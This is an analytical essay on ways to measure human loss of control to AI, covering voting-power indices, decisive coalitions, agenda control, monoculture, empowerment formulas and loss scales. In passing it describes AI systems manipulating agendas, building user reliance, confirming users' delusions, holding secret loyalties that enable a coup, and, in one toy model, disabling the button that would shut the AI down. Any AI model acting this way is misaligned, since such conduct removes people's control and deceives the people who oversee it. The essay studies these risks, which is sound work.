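If an AI system casts A's 50 votes and people cast the rest, B and C together have 50 votes, one short of the threshold. They can block the AI by voting together, but they can't pass anything without it. If the AI instead casts B's 49 votes, its share of power is only 1/5, and A and C can pass a measure without it.

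The human share of the Banzhaf index could serve as an index of human control. It would be 0.40 if the AI held 50 votes and 0.80 if it held 49. Several problems limit its use as a measure of loss of control.

Other reasonable indices give different numbers. The Shapley-Shubik index considers every order in which voters could join a coalition and, in each order, credits the voter who completes a majority. It gives A 2/3 of the power instead of 3/5, which would lower the human share from 0.40 to 0.33 without any change in the votes.

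Another problem with the shares is that they always add up to 100%, so one voter's loss is always another's gain. Suppose the group changes its rules to require all 100 votes. Each of the three voters now has a 1/3 share, so B's share rises from 20% to 33%. But if the others vote at random, B's chance of changing the result is 25% under both rules. A's chance falls from 75% to 25%, and nobody's chance rises. The chance of changing the result is therefore a better measure of loss than the share.

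The chance that one person's vote decides the outcome becomes tiny in large groups. In an election with a million voters who all choose at random, it is about 0.08% for each voter. By this measure, someone who lost the right to vote would lose 0.08 percentage points of control, which surely understates the loss.

Both versions of the Banzhaf index also give every combination of votes the same weight, as if each voter tossed a coin. But A would win every time if B and C always disagreed, and C would never matter if A and B always agreed. Models that use real voting patterns give different results, but the coin-toss version is still useful for measuring what the rules allow, since alliances can change.

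### The RAND model of decisive coalitions

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) measures power by which groups can make a decision. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into a collective choice. A coalition is decisive if its members can together settle the choice, and minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. For example, if A, B and C hold 50, 49 and 1 votes and a majority decides, A and B form a minimal coalition, as do A and C. All three together are decisive but not minimal, because either B or C could leave and the remaining two could still decide.

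Moon and Boudreaux add AI systems to such groups and track how the decisive coalitions change. They propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition (how many members are people and how many are AI systems). They also identify three ways AI reduces human agency, which they call human disenfranchisement, AI enfranchisement and AI agenda control.

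A hypothetical licensing board with seven members shows how the metrics respond. Any four members can approve a licence, so there are 35 minimal coalitions of four people.

Human disenfranchisement means that fewer people have a role in decisions. Suppose the city cuts the board to three people because software now does most of the work, and any two of them can approve a licence. The minimal coalitions shrink from four people to two, and their number falls from 35 to 3. AI's share of voting power is still zero because no AI system has a vote.

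AI enfranchisement means that AI systems gain decision power of their own. Suppose AI systems replace the board's members one at a time, and four votes are still enough:

| Seats held by AI | Minimal coalitions of people only | Mixed | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 15 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 30 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 34 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 34 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 35 |

The minimal coalitions have four members in every row, so only their membership changes. The first AI system holds only a seventh of the voting power, but adding it removes 20 of the 35 all-human coalitions. The fourth removes only the last remaining one, but after that people can't approve a licence by themselves. Moon and Boudreaux say that their metrics can detect nonlinear acceleration, and this table does contain a sharp change, but the number of coalitions removed is a poor guide to which step matters most.

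They suggest that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions in areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. A rule that AI must never be able to decide alone would be much weaker than a rule that people must always be able to decide without AI. With three AI members, every decisive coalition on the board includes at least one person. The same is true when an AI casts 50 of the 100 votes, but in that case people can't pass anything without the AI.

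In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Moon and Boudreaux propose monitoring how far a group is from this state. The three divisions of 100 votes in the earlier table have three, two and one minimal coalitions, so the last, in which A has 51 votes, has reached the end state.

Taken alone, the end state measures concentration of power, not loss of human control. A board of seven independent AI members has 35 minimal coalitions, so it is far from the end state even though people have lost all their votes. A jury whose twelve members must all agree on either verdict has only one minimal coalition, the whole jury, but the jurors share power equally. The size and composition of the coalitions, together with their number, distinguish these cases.

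The size metric also captures the kind of coup Davidson and colleagues worry about, if the coalition includes the people needed to carry out a decision. Suppose a general could seize the capital with any 3,000 of the army's 10,000 soldiers. The minimal coalition is then 3,001 people, including the general. If obedient robots replace 2,000 soldiers, the general needs only 1,000 others. If they replace 3,000, the general needs nobody else, although soldiers still make up 70% of the army. Real coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

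In this example, the composition metric would be reassuring, because the final coalition is 100% human if the robots are treated as the general's tools. If the robots could refuse orders, they would count as members, and the coalition would be almost entirely AI. A modeller therefore has to know how the robots would respond to an illegal order before counting members, and even a careful count would be wrong if the robots had a secret loyalty.

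Most organisations also lack a voting rule that shows which coalitions are decisive. A hospital may give a doctor the final say on a treatment, but an insurer can refuse to pay and a pharmacist can refuse to supply the drug. An organisation chart may not show who could have forced or stopped a decision, so identifying the decisive coalition takes interviews or experiments. In an interview published by RAND, Boudreaux says that he and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" to assess how a new AI model might affect human decision-making. These audits could eventually supply the data needed to identify decisive coalitions.

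### Agenda control

In AI agenda control, an AI system shapes which options reach the people who decide. Boudreaux calls it the most subtle of the three pathways because people don't know about the options the AI has left out.

Suppose a committee of seven people has to fund one of 200 grant applications, and an AI system picks a shortlist of five. The members all agree on how good each application is. The AI can still get any of their top 196 funded by listing it with four that they like less. Yet each member still has a seventh of the voting power and the AI has none, so the HHI, the Banzhaf index and the list of minimal coalitions in the final vote all stay the same.

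Sometimes an AI could control the outcome without removing any options. Consider three councillors choosing what to build on an empty site:

| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Library | Park | Pool |
| Ben | Park | Pool | Library |
| Carla | Pool | Library | Park |

Two of the three councillors prefer the library to the park, two prefer the park to the pool, and two prefer the pool to the library. If the council first votes between the library and the park, the library wins but then loses to the pool. If it starts with the park and the pool, the library is the final winner, and if it starts with the pool and the library, the park is. An AI system that only schedules the votes can therefore choose the result. Councillors who foresaw the second vote could vote strategically, but the result would still depend on the order.

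Preferences don't always form such a cycle, and a real committee can often reject a shortlist or ask for more options. People controlled agendas long before AI, for example as committee chairs or civil servants who draft a minister's options. If an AI takes over drawing up the shortlist from a human assistant, it gains power that the assistant loses, but the committee may be no worse off.

One could measure the committee's loss of control by having someone else draw up a second shortlist for a random sample of decisions and asking a similar committee to choose from it. The two committees might choose different winners even if human assistants had drawn up both shortlists, so one would also need to measure how often that happens. Suppose the winners differ in 30 of 100 cases when the AI draws up one of the shortlists, and in 25 of 100 when two human assistants work separately. Most of the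 30% then has little to do with AI, and some of the remaining difference might come from the AI finding good applications that the assistants missed.

This test works because the 200 applications exist whether or not the AI lists them. The test is much harder to apply when the AI invents the options. If a minister asks an AI system for five ways to reduce traffic, there is no complete list to compare its suggestions with. Other advisers could propose more, but nobody would know how many good ideas were still missing.

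### When many organisations use the same model

Power can also become concentrated when separate organisations let the same AI model make their decisions. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) warns that a few companies and models will probably dominate AI agents at first, so that a few models in effect make decisions that millions of people used to make. The public can vote out a president who takes more risks than it wants, but it has no such power over a model's attitude to risk. People may also be unable to find out what an AI agent did or why, and so can't judge whether they would have agreed to it.

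If three of the licensing board's seven members are independent AI systems, each has a seventh of the power and together they have 43%. If all three run the same model and always vote alike, they form a bloc with three votes, which wins unless all four people vote against it. Counting the bloc as one voter, there are 22 cases in which a winning group would lose if a particular voter left. The bloc is that voter in 14 of them, which gives it 64% of the power.

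Researchers call the widespread use of one algorithm algorithmic monoculture. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 30% of suitable applicants. If their mistakes are independent, an applicant's chance of rejection by all ten is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. The chance is much higher if some of the employers use the same model and so make the same mistakes:

| Employers using the same model | Chance that all ten wrongly reject a suitable applicant |
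|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0006% |
| 5 | 0.07% |
| 8 | 2.7% |
| 10 | 30% |

Every employer has the same error rate throughout, so testing each one separately would reveal nothing. Most of the harm comes with the last two employers. Going from five to eight raises the chance by under 3 percentage points, and going from eight to ten raises it by 27.

Human recruiters don't make independent mistakes either, since many of them distrust the same accents or gaps in a CV. So the starting chance was never as low as 6 in a million. Employers can also give the same model different instructions, which would make its mistakes less uniform.

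Monoculture can hurt employers as well as applicants. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in a 2021 paper that firms that all adopt one algorithm can end up with worse hires overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than any firm's own judgement. If two firms use the same ranking, the second to choose takes the next person on a list with the same mistakes, whereas a separate assessment would have given it new information. Each firm may still be better off adopting the algorithm whatever the other does, so competition alone won't necessarily solve the problem.

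Using different models reduces concentration less than one might expect, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to have more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. The study tested models rather than employers, so it doesn't show how often every employer rejects the same real applicant.

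Correlated decisions do not always mean concentrated power. If a quirk that nobody knows about makes ten employers' software reject the same applicant, the applicant loses all ten chances, but no person or company has gained the ability to choose who gets hired. A developer who could alter the software to make all ten employers favour graduates of one university would have power over hiring, even if they never used it. A modeller should therefore record how similar the decisions are separately from who can change them.

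### Why a provider's market share is a weak proxy

AI providers' market shares are easier to obtain than a list of decisive coalitions, and an HHI calculated from them would be simple to update every year. But that HHI could overstate or understate how concentrated decision power is.

Customers usually decide what a model does for them. A bank that buys its model from the market leader still sets its own lending policy. If one provider had 60% of the market and its customers were 1,000 banks with different policies, loan decisions could still be quite dispersed. Revenue also depends on how much computing customers use, and a programming task may use far more than a decision to refuse a loan.

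In other cases, market share understates concentration. A company with 2% of all AI sales could supply every robot in one army. Buying from several companies doesn't necessarily spread control, because an army with four equal suppliers would have an HHI of 2,500 even if all its robots obeyed the same commander. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from multiple providers and also ensure that no one person directs enough of it to stage a coup. Using multiple providers gives some protection against a secret loyalty built in by one company, but only the limit on command protects against an army that is openly loyal to one person.

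Market share also counts each company as a single holder of power. A provider's share would be the same whether its chief executive could change the model's instructions alone or needed ten people to agree.

The most important AI systems might not be on the market. Davidson and colleagues worry that executives or officials could keep the most capable AI for themselves. They estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between 1 million and 10 billion human-equivalent copies of such a system if AI used computation as efficiently as the human brain. Even 1 million would be a very large workforce for a few people to direct. If the company used all the copies internally, they would add nothing to its sales, and its measured market share could fall while its leaders' power grew.

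## Measuring what individuals can still decide

One person's control can be measured by how much they can determine in their own life, such as which doctor they see or where their savings go. Votes and coalitions are of little help here, because a single vote almost never decides a large election. Researchers have proposed several formulas for measuring individual control, mostly as goals for AI systems to pursue. One large study has also looked for signs of lost control in people's conversations with an AI assistant.

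### Empowerment in bits

Suppose a patient can choose among eight clinics, each offering a different treatment, until her insurer's AI system stops approving six of them. Her empowerment falls from 3 bits to 1 bit. A bit is one choice between two options, so singling out one of eight clinics takes three bits (2 × 2 × 2 = 8), and choosing between the remaining two takes one.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as a measure of how much an agent, such as a person, animal or robot, can influence what it later perceives. It is the largest amount of information that the agent's actions can carry about the resulting state:

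E = max [H(S) − H(S|A)]

Here A is the action, S is the state afterwards, and H is entropy, as in Douer and Meyer's measure. The difference in brackets is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the outcome. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, because empowerment depends on what the agent could do, not on what it does. If the patient picked each of the eight clinics equally often, H(S) would be 3 bits. H(S|A) would be zero, because her choice determines where she goes.

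Having many possible outcomes isn't enough. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) compares a light switch with a dial that sets a random brightness whenever someone turns it. The switch gives 1 bit. The dial gives 0 bits even if it has eight brightness levels, because turning it carries no information about which level comes next. (If leaving the dial alone also counts as an action, it gives about 0.7 bits, which is still less than the switch.)

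*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) motivates the idea with the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even when they have no bottle to open, because it prepares them for things they might want to do later. Empowerment tries to measure this preparedness without specifying a goal. This is an advantage for measuring control, since nobody could list the goals of a whole population.

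Bits also meet some of the requirements for a unit of loss. The number of bits before the change gives a baseline, and bits add up across independent choices. A patient who can choose among eight clinics and two banks has 16 combinations, or 4 bits, which is 3 + 1. But losing one bit matters more in some cases than in others. Going from 1,024 options to 512 removes one bit, and so does going from two options to one, but only the second change leaves the person with no choice.

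The result also depends on which differences count as outcomes. If each clinic has two waiting rooms, the patient has 16 outcomes and 4 bits, and the insurer could offset the loss of half the clinics by adding more waiting rooms. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that this kind of distortion has no upper limit. In their example, a person has four possible goals and three moves, and an AI system decides which controls work:

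| What works | Distinguishable courses of events | Empowerment | Goals the person can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven switches that affect none of the goals | 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 | 9 bits | 0 of 4 |
| The controls for the goals | 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 | 3.7 bits | 4 of 4 |

In the top row, the person can flip one of seven switches or none at each move. In the bottom row, they can reach any of four goals at any of three moves, or never. An AI system that maximised empowerment would give them the switches, even though the switches are useless.

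### Averaging over what people might want

Turner and colleagues' measure, POWER, takes account of goals without requiring us to know which ones a person has. The calculation starts with many possible reward functions, each of which assigns a value to every outcome. For each function, we find the best value the person could obtain from their current position, and POWER is the average of these best values. Turner and colleagues developed it to study why AI systems with many different goals might all tend to seek power, but the same calculation works for people.

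If each clinic's value to the patient is a random number between 0 and 1, the best of k clinics is worth k / (k + 1) on average. Her POWER is therefore 0.89 with eight clinics, 0.67 with two and 0.50 with one. Losing her last alternative lowers it by 0.17, whereas going from 1,024 clinics to 512 lowers it by only 0.001. POWER matches most people's sense of what matters better than bits do.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, objects that POWER depends on the assumed distribution of rewards and mixes the ability to steer with luck. In the clinic example, if nearly everyone preferred the same clinic, closing the other seven would barely change POWER. A patient with only one clinic has a POWER of 0.50 even though she can't choose anything, and her score would rise if that clinic improved.

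### Adding up power across people

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure power by how many goals a person could attain. For each possible goal g, they estimate the probability p(g) that the person would attain it if they tried. The estimate uses a model of the person's beliefs, habits and mistakes. Individual power is then

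I = log₂ Σ p(g)²

where the sum runs over all the goals. Someone who can attain either of two goals for certain has a power of 1 bit. Someone with four goals and a 50% chance of attaining whichever one they pursue has 0 bits, because 4 × 0.5² = 1. The exponent could be any number above 1, and Heitzig and Potham choose 2. Any such exponent gives reliable options more weight than uncertain ones.

Accounting for mistakes changes how a measure rates very long menus. In a standard model of imperfect choice that Heitzig and Potham also use, someone might find the health plan they want 53% of the time on a menu of 19, but only 17% of the time on a menu of 100. With the longer menu, their empowerment, which ignores mistakes, rises from 4.2 to 6.6 bits, while their power on Heitzig and Potham's measure falls from 2.4 to 1.5 bits. An AI system could therefore reduce someone's control by offering more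 options.

The total for a group is not the sum of its members' power. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive this formula from a list of conditions that they think an aggregate should satisfy:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × I)

The sum runs over all the people, and ξ sets how strongly the formula penalises inequality. With ξ = 1, different ways of dividing 6 bits between two people give these results:

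| Ana's power | Ben's power | Aggregate power |
|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 3 bits | 2.0 bits |
| 4 bits | 2 bits | 1.7 bits |
| 5 bits | 1 bit | 0.9 bits |
| 6 bits | 0 bits | 0.0 bits |

Heitzig and Potham make the aggregate averse to inequality to prevent disempowerment. An AI system that maximised the plain sum might concentrate power in a few people, whose gains would offset everyone else's losses. They also want to protect each person's last bit of choice, which they connect to the idea that everyone has some minimal rights. If one person loses their only bit, no gain to one other person who also started with 1 bit can make up for it when ξ = 1, and no gains to seven such people can when ξ = 3. They accept that conditions this strict may seem extreme.

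This provides a rule for transfers of control, which the other measures lack. When the delivery company's software took route choices away from the drivers, a plain sum could have shown a gain, but the aggregate would probably show a loss if the drivers had little power to begin with. The size of the loss depends on ξ, which is a value judgement, as is the weight of a large decision relative to a small one. The aggregate also falls when the population grows. Two people with 3 bits each give an aggregate of 2 bits, but four such people give 1 bit. A modeller would therefore have to hold the population fixed to avoid counting births as disempowerment.

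The aggregate can also be high when people have lost control over an AI system. In one of Heitzig and Potham's toy models, the AI usually leaves its pause button working but disables the button that would destroy it, because destruction would permanently remove help that people rely on. People could then attain more of their goals, but they couldn't permanently shut the system down.

### A remote control without labels

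Someone receives a universal remote control with eight unlabelled buttons, each of which selects a different television channel. One could object that these formulas would credit the owner with a lot of power even though they can't choose what to watch. Here are the results for a single press, counting only the eight channels as goals:

| Measure | Correct labels | No labels | Every label wrong |
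|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting the wanted channel | 100% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Empowerment | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| POWER | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Heitzig and Potham's individual power | 3 bits | −3 bits | Minus infinity |

The objection succeeds against empowerment and POWER. Empowerment requires that the buttons reliably do different things and that the owner can perceive the results, but the owner need not know the results in advance. Salge and colleagues accept that an agent can have high empowerment while knowing little about its environment. POWER assumes that the owner makes the best possible choice, which is impossible without knowing what the buttons do.

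Heitzig and Potham's measure handles the case much better. Without labels, the owner has a one-in-eight chance of getting whichever channel they want, so the measure gives log₂(8 × (1/8)²) = −3 bits. Their 2025 paper gives properly labelled buttons as an example of how an AI system could increase people's power. However, the result depends on how accurately the modeller represents what the owner knows. If the modeller wrongly assumed that the owner had memorised the buttons, the unlabelled remote would also get 3 bits. Modellers could check such assumptions by asking people to bring about a particular result and counting how often they succeed.

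The objection is also weaker when people can experiment. The owner could press seven buttons, note the channels and infer the eighth. The remote would then be as good as a labelled one. Experimenting works for television because a wrong press wastes only a few seconds, but not for choosing an operation or a pension, where people may get only one try.

Wrong labels cause a different problem for anyone measuring control from usage logs, because goals and outcomes can be strongly linked statistically even when nobody gets what they want. If everyone who wants the news gets sport, and vice versa, an observer can tell from the result exactly what each person wanted. In a two-goal example by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, the outcome carries 0.9 bits of information about the person's goal whether they attain it 90% of the time or never.

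They suggest calculating two statistics from logs: how often people achieve their goal, and how often they would achieve it by chance. For the remote with correct labels, these are 100% and 12.5%. Without labels, both are 12.5%, which correctly shows that the owner has no control over the channel. However, a log of button presses doesn't include what each person wanted, so someone has to record that separately.

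The owner could also ask an AI system which button to press. Honest answers would work as well as labels, but the owner would control the television only as long as the system kept giving honest answers.

### An adviser that only gives advice

Oberman models a person who is always free to ignore an AI adviser but gradually stops doing so. Let ε be the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. It changes from one round to the next according to

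new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

where η is how strongly the adviser's messages build reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. With monthly rounds, η = 0.1 and δ = 0, someone who starts by following none of the advice follows 10% after one month and 72% after a year.

The paper's disempowerment index is the value that the person could initially have attained alone, minus the expected value of what they attain with the adviser. Take a saver whose own choices would be worth 80 points. An adviser that earns commission recommends products worth 50 points to her, and an honest one recommends products worth 90. The example ignores effects on later rounds, and the last column assumes that the worst possible advice would be worth nothing:

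| Time | Share of advice followed | Index with commission | Index with honest adviser | Value she can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| 1 month | 10% | 3 | −1 | 72 |
| 1 year | 72% | 22 | −7 | 23 |

The commission adviser's recommendations are equally bad throughout, but they do seven times as much damage after a year because the saver follows more of them.

With the honest adviser, the index is negative, which means the saver is better off. But the value she can guarantee herself, whatever the adviser recommends, falls from 80 to 23. Oberman uses this guarantee to define human power, and connects it to the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that people are unfree if they depend on someone else's arbitrary will, even if that person treats them well. The index measures how much harm the adviser has done. A modeller who wants to measure loss of control also needs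 the guarantee, which measures how much harm the adviser could do, because a software update could replace an honest adviser with a dishonest one.

Oberman also proves that an adviser rewarded for the user's approval in each round has an incentive to build reliance if it plans far enough ahead. In one example, the best strategy builds reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but never in sessions of 15. Resetting the adviser's memory often enough removes this incentive, and a fixed cap on its influence limits how far the guarantee can fall. Neither restores value that the person has already lost. The model is deliberately simple, so these results don't show how often real assistants behave this way.

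The index uses the person's original goals throughout and doesn't account for changes in them, which Oberman leaves to future work. Suppose the saver wanted a secure pension, but after a year with the adviser she prefers risky investments. The index then shows a loss even if she changed her mind for good reasons, such as an inheritance that made her less dependent on the pension. Using her new goals instead would let the adviser erase the loss by persuading her to want whatever it sells. Choosing between the two sets of goals requires knowing whether the adviser informed her or manipulated her, which can't be determined from the index.

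The model has two other gaps. It excludes people who use advice to make their own plans, such as a driver who infers from a recommended turn that there is traffic ahead and takes a third route. Its baseline is also always what people could initially do alone, even if their skills have since faded.

For short tasks, a randomised trial can estimate the index. The 2024 trial of physicians with and without a language model gives an index of −2 points, which is not statistically significant. Longer trials would be much harder, because a comparison group would have to be kept away from AI advice for the months or years over which reliance builds up.

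### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Oberman's model leaves out changes in beliefs and values, which are central to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of disempowerment in real use. The study analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. Both lead researchers worked at Anthropic, and its models rated the conversations.

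Under one definition, a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or act against their values. For example, someone might be deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant could mislead her into thinking the forest is scrubland, pressure her into ranking economic needs above nature, or write a public comment for her that misstates her position.

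A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes, and rated it as none, mild, moderate or severe. They also looked for signs that the disempowerment had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that the AI had written:

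| Type | Example of severe potential | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI | 0.01% to 0.076% | None found |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% |

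The last column also covers conversations with only moderate potential, so one can't divide 0.048% by 0.076% to find how often severe potential leads to harm.

Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of all use. Some users asked the AI what to write before nearly every message to a romantic interest and sent its answers word for word. Some users who sent AI-written messages later told the AI that the words hadn't felt like their own.

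Sharma and colleagues compared the AI's ratings with human labels, and more than 95% were within one level of the human rating. This is a fairly loose test on a four-level scale, since rating a moderate case as severe still counts as a success. An initial filter removed conversations that seemed irrelevant, and it kept almost 90% of those rated moderate or severe for potential or for related risk factors, such as the user's vulnerability.

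Small classification errors can greatly distort estimates of rare events. The 0.076% corresponds to 1,140 conversations. If the classifier wrongly rated just 0.05% of harmless conversations as severe, about 750 of those would be false positives. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise. They think the figures for disempowerment that actually happened are probably too low, because many people never return to a conversation to report regret, and others never realise they hold a false belief. This seems plausible, but false positives would make the figures too high.

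In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of positive ratings than average, as did those in which users had adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average where users had acted against their values or adopted values that weren't their own, probably because the signs used to identify these cases often included regret. User approval is therefore a poor measure of control, especially when users haven't noticed that a belief is false. Oberman's adviser is also rewarded for user approval, which gives it a reason to build reliance.

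In the same sample, potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the riskiest topics. The cause is unclear. People may have become more willing to discuss personal problems with an AI, or the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

### From conversations to people

A rate per conversation is useful for comparing topics or model versions, and for estimating a safety team's workload. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. But the rate doesn't measure how many people are affected.

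Suppose 100,000 people have a million conversations in a month, and 760 of those conversations are severe. If each involves a different person, 0.76% of the users are affected. If 20 people have 38 severe conversations each, only 0.02% are affected, but those 20 are probably in serious trouble. The study can't distinguish these cases because it looked at each conversation separately.

The risk over time is equally uncertain. If every conversation had an independent 0.076% chance of being severe, someone who had 1,000 conversations a year would have a 53% chance of at least one severe conversation that year. But severe conversations probably cluster among people who are already vulnerable, so most heavy users would have a much lower risk and a few would have a much higher one.

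The rate also depends on what else people use the chatbot for. If software conversations doubled and everything else stayed the same, total conversations would grow by 40%. Assuming almost no severe reality distortion potential occurs in software conversations, its rate would fall from 0.076% to about 0.054%, even though just as many people would be having their delusions confirmed. Reporting the number of affected people per 100,000 users would avoid this problem, but researchers would have to link each user's conversations, which raises privacy concerns.

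Even a rate per person would not measure loss without a baseline. Some people who asked an AI whether their partner was a narcissist would otherwise have asked a friend just as eager to agree. Others would have asked nobody and stayed in an abusive relationship. To find out how much control AI adds or removes, researchers would need to compare similar people with and without access to it. Sharma and colleagues recommend randomised trials, interviews, and studies that follow users across several conversations.

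The study covers even less of what happens to a society. It includes only people who talk to a chatbot, so it misses a loan applicant whom a bank's software rejects. Its definition also takes a person's circumstances as given. By this definition, a prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his values is not situationally disempowered, even though he might have close to 0 bits of empowerment. If AI gradually closed off people's options in the same way, the rate per conversation might not change.

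## Turning a fall in control into a size of loss

A share of decisions, a recovery curve, a list of coalitions and a number of bits all describe how much control people have at one moment. The size of a loss also depends on how long it lasts and how many people it affects. A hospital that can't overrule its AI for an hour has lost less than one that can't overrule it for ten years. Stix and colleagues have come closest to putting such losses on one scale, using dollars. One could instead add up the shortfall in control itself, year by year.

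### Apollo Research's dollar scale

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and governments. They found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four definitions of loss of control, and kept the 12 whose outcomes were concrete enough to price. They plot these on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Both axes use the same formula:

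score = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A cost of $1 scores 0, and $550 trillion, roughly the cost assigned to human extinction, scores 100. Each tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points.

A cost of $1.4 billion scores 62 (100 × 9.146 / 14.740). Stix and colleagues call anything below this a "deviation" rather than a loss of control. They call outcomes above it "bounded" loss of control if people can contain them at great cost, and those at the top of the scale, such as extinction, "strict" loss of control. The $1.4 billion is an inflation-adjusted threshold from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. The assessment's threshold for earthquakes and hurricanes was $100 million, which would put the boundary at 55 after the same adjustment.

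A cost of $30 billion scores 71, and Stix and colleagues give this as the lower end of the range they plotted. However, their appendix prices two scenarios well below it. Here are five of the 12, with scores calculated from the formula:

| Scenario | Basis for the price | Estimated cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI hacks into financial systems and steals billions | The amount stolen | $3 billion | 64 |
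| AI email assistants make people anxious and distrustful | One year of extra medical costs in the US | $6.3 billion | 66 |
| Military AI starts skirmishes between the US and China | Lost trade in a conflict over Taiwan | $5.5 trillion | 86 |
| An engineered pandemic kills 25–35% of people | $50,000 per death | $120 trillion | 96 |
| Human extinction | Average of the world's wealth and an estimate based on $50,000 per life | $543.5 trillion | 100 |

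Each of the 12 scenarios has one dollar figure for both severity and persistence, so the second axis adds no information. Stix and colleagues did this because the persistence of a hypothetical event is hard to price, and because they consider the two nearly equivalent for these scenarios. For a loss of control, the two can differ greatly. Suppose a one-day failure of a payment system costs $10 billion, while a benefits agency whose AI nobody can override any longer costs $100 million a year for a century. Both losses total $10 billion, so both events score 68 for severity and 68 for persistence.

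The email scenario has a similar problem. In the original story, everyone takes years to notice what the assistants are doing, but the estimate covers only one year of costs. Ten years of costs would total $63 billion and raise the score from 66 to 73. Stix and colleagues list cases where severity and persistence diverge as a topic for further research.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) treats recovery separately by first classifying scenarios by whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It puts gradual disempowerment in the extremely costly group, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect it to be effectively irreversible. A separate axis for persistence would show this disagreement, but someone would still have to resolve it before placing the scenario on the graph.

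The logarithm lets events of very different sizes fit on one graph, but the scores are poor measures of size. Extinction scores 100 and a $30 billion event scores 71, although extinction costs about 18,000 times as much. The scores also can't be added. Two events that cost $1.4 billion each score 62, but their combined cost of $2.8 billion scores 64, not 124. A modeller could avoid both problems by using the dollar amounts directly.

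Even then, the largest figures depend on the dollar value assigned to a life. US regulators typically use more than $10 million per life, not $50,000. At $10 million, the pandemic would cost $24,000 trillion and score 111, above the scale's intended maximum of 100.

Stix and colleagues leave out human disempowerment, which is the biggest gap for measuring control. They list as an open question how to quantify it when it doesn't imply extinction. Yet two of their four extinction scenarios began as arguments about disempowerment. The philosopher Leonard Dung defines permanent disempowerment as humanity never again being able to determine its own future, and Joseph Carlsmith calls extinction "one salient route" to it. Stix and colleagues quantify both scenarios as extinction. This is defensible for Dung's, since he thinks extinction is the most likely form of disempowerment, but it leaves no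 estimate of the loss if people survive and prosper without deciding anything. The filter for concreteness makes this gap likely, because it is hard to quantify the loss when people lose control but nothing is destroyed.

Apollo Research's summary of the work, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), calls the three categories "approximate rather than numerically sharp". They are useful for distinguishing a deleted database from a catastrophe. Stix and colleagues also suggest measuring severity differently, by giving each affected person a number from 0 to 1 for how much their health has suffered. One could score each person's loss of control the same way.

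### Control-years

Health economists already combine severity and duration in this way. A year in full health counts as one quality-adjusted life year, and a year in a state half as good counts as 0.5. For control, let B be the baseline and Cₜ the control index in year t. The loss is

L = Σ (B − Cₜ)

where the sum runs over the years. One control-year is a complete loss of control in one domain for a year, or a loss of half for two years.

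Two invented cases both start at 0.9. In a crisis, people's control over the electricity grid falls to 0.3 for two years and then recovers fully. In a slow decline, simplified here to a single step, control over lending falls to 0.8 and stays there for 50 years. The loss is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 control-years in the crisis and 0.1 × 50 = 5 in the decline. The decline is about four times as large, although the loss in any single year is too small to cause alarm.

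This unit partly solves the problem of measuring losses that happen without a distinct event. If an index falls steadily from 0.90 to 0.50 over twenty years, the loss is 4 control-years, however the modeller divides the period. The loss then grows by 0.4 control-years every year until people regain some control.

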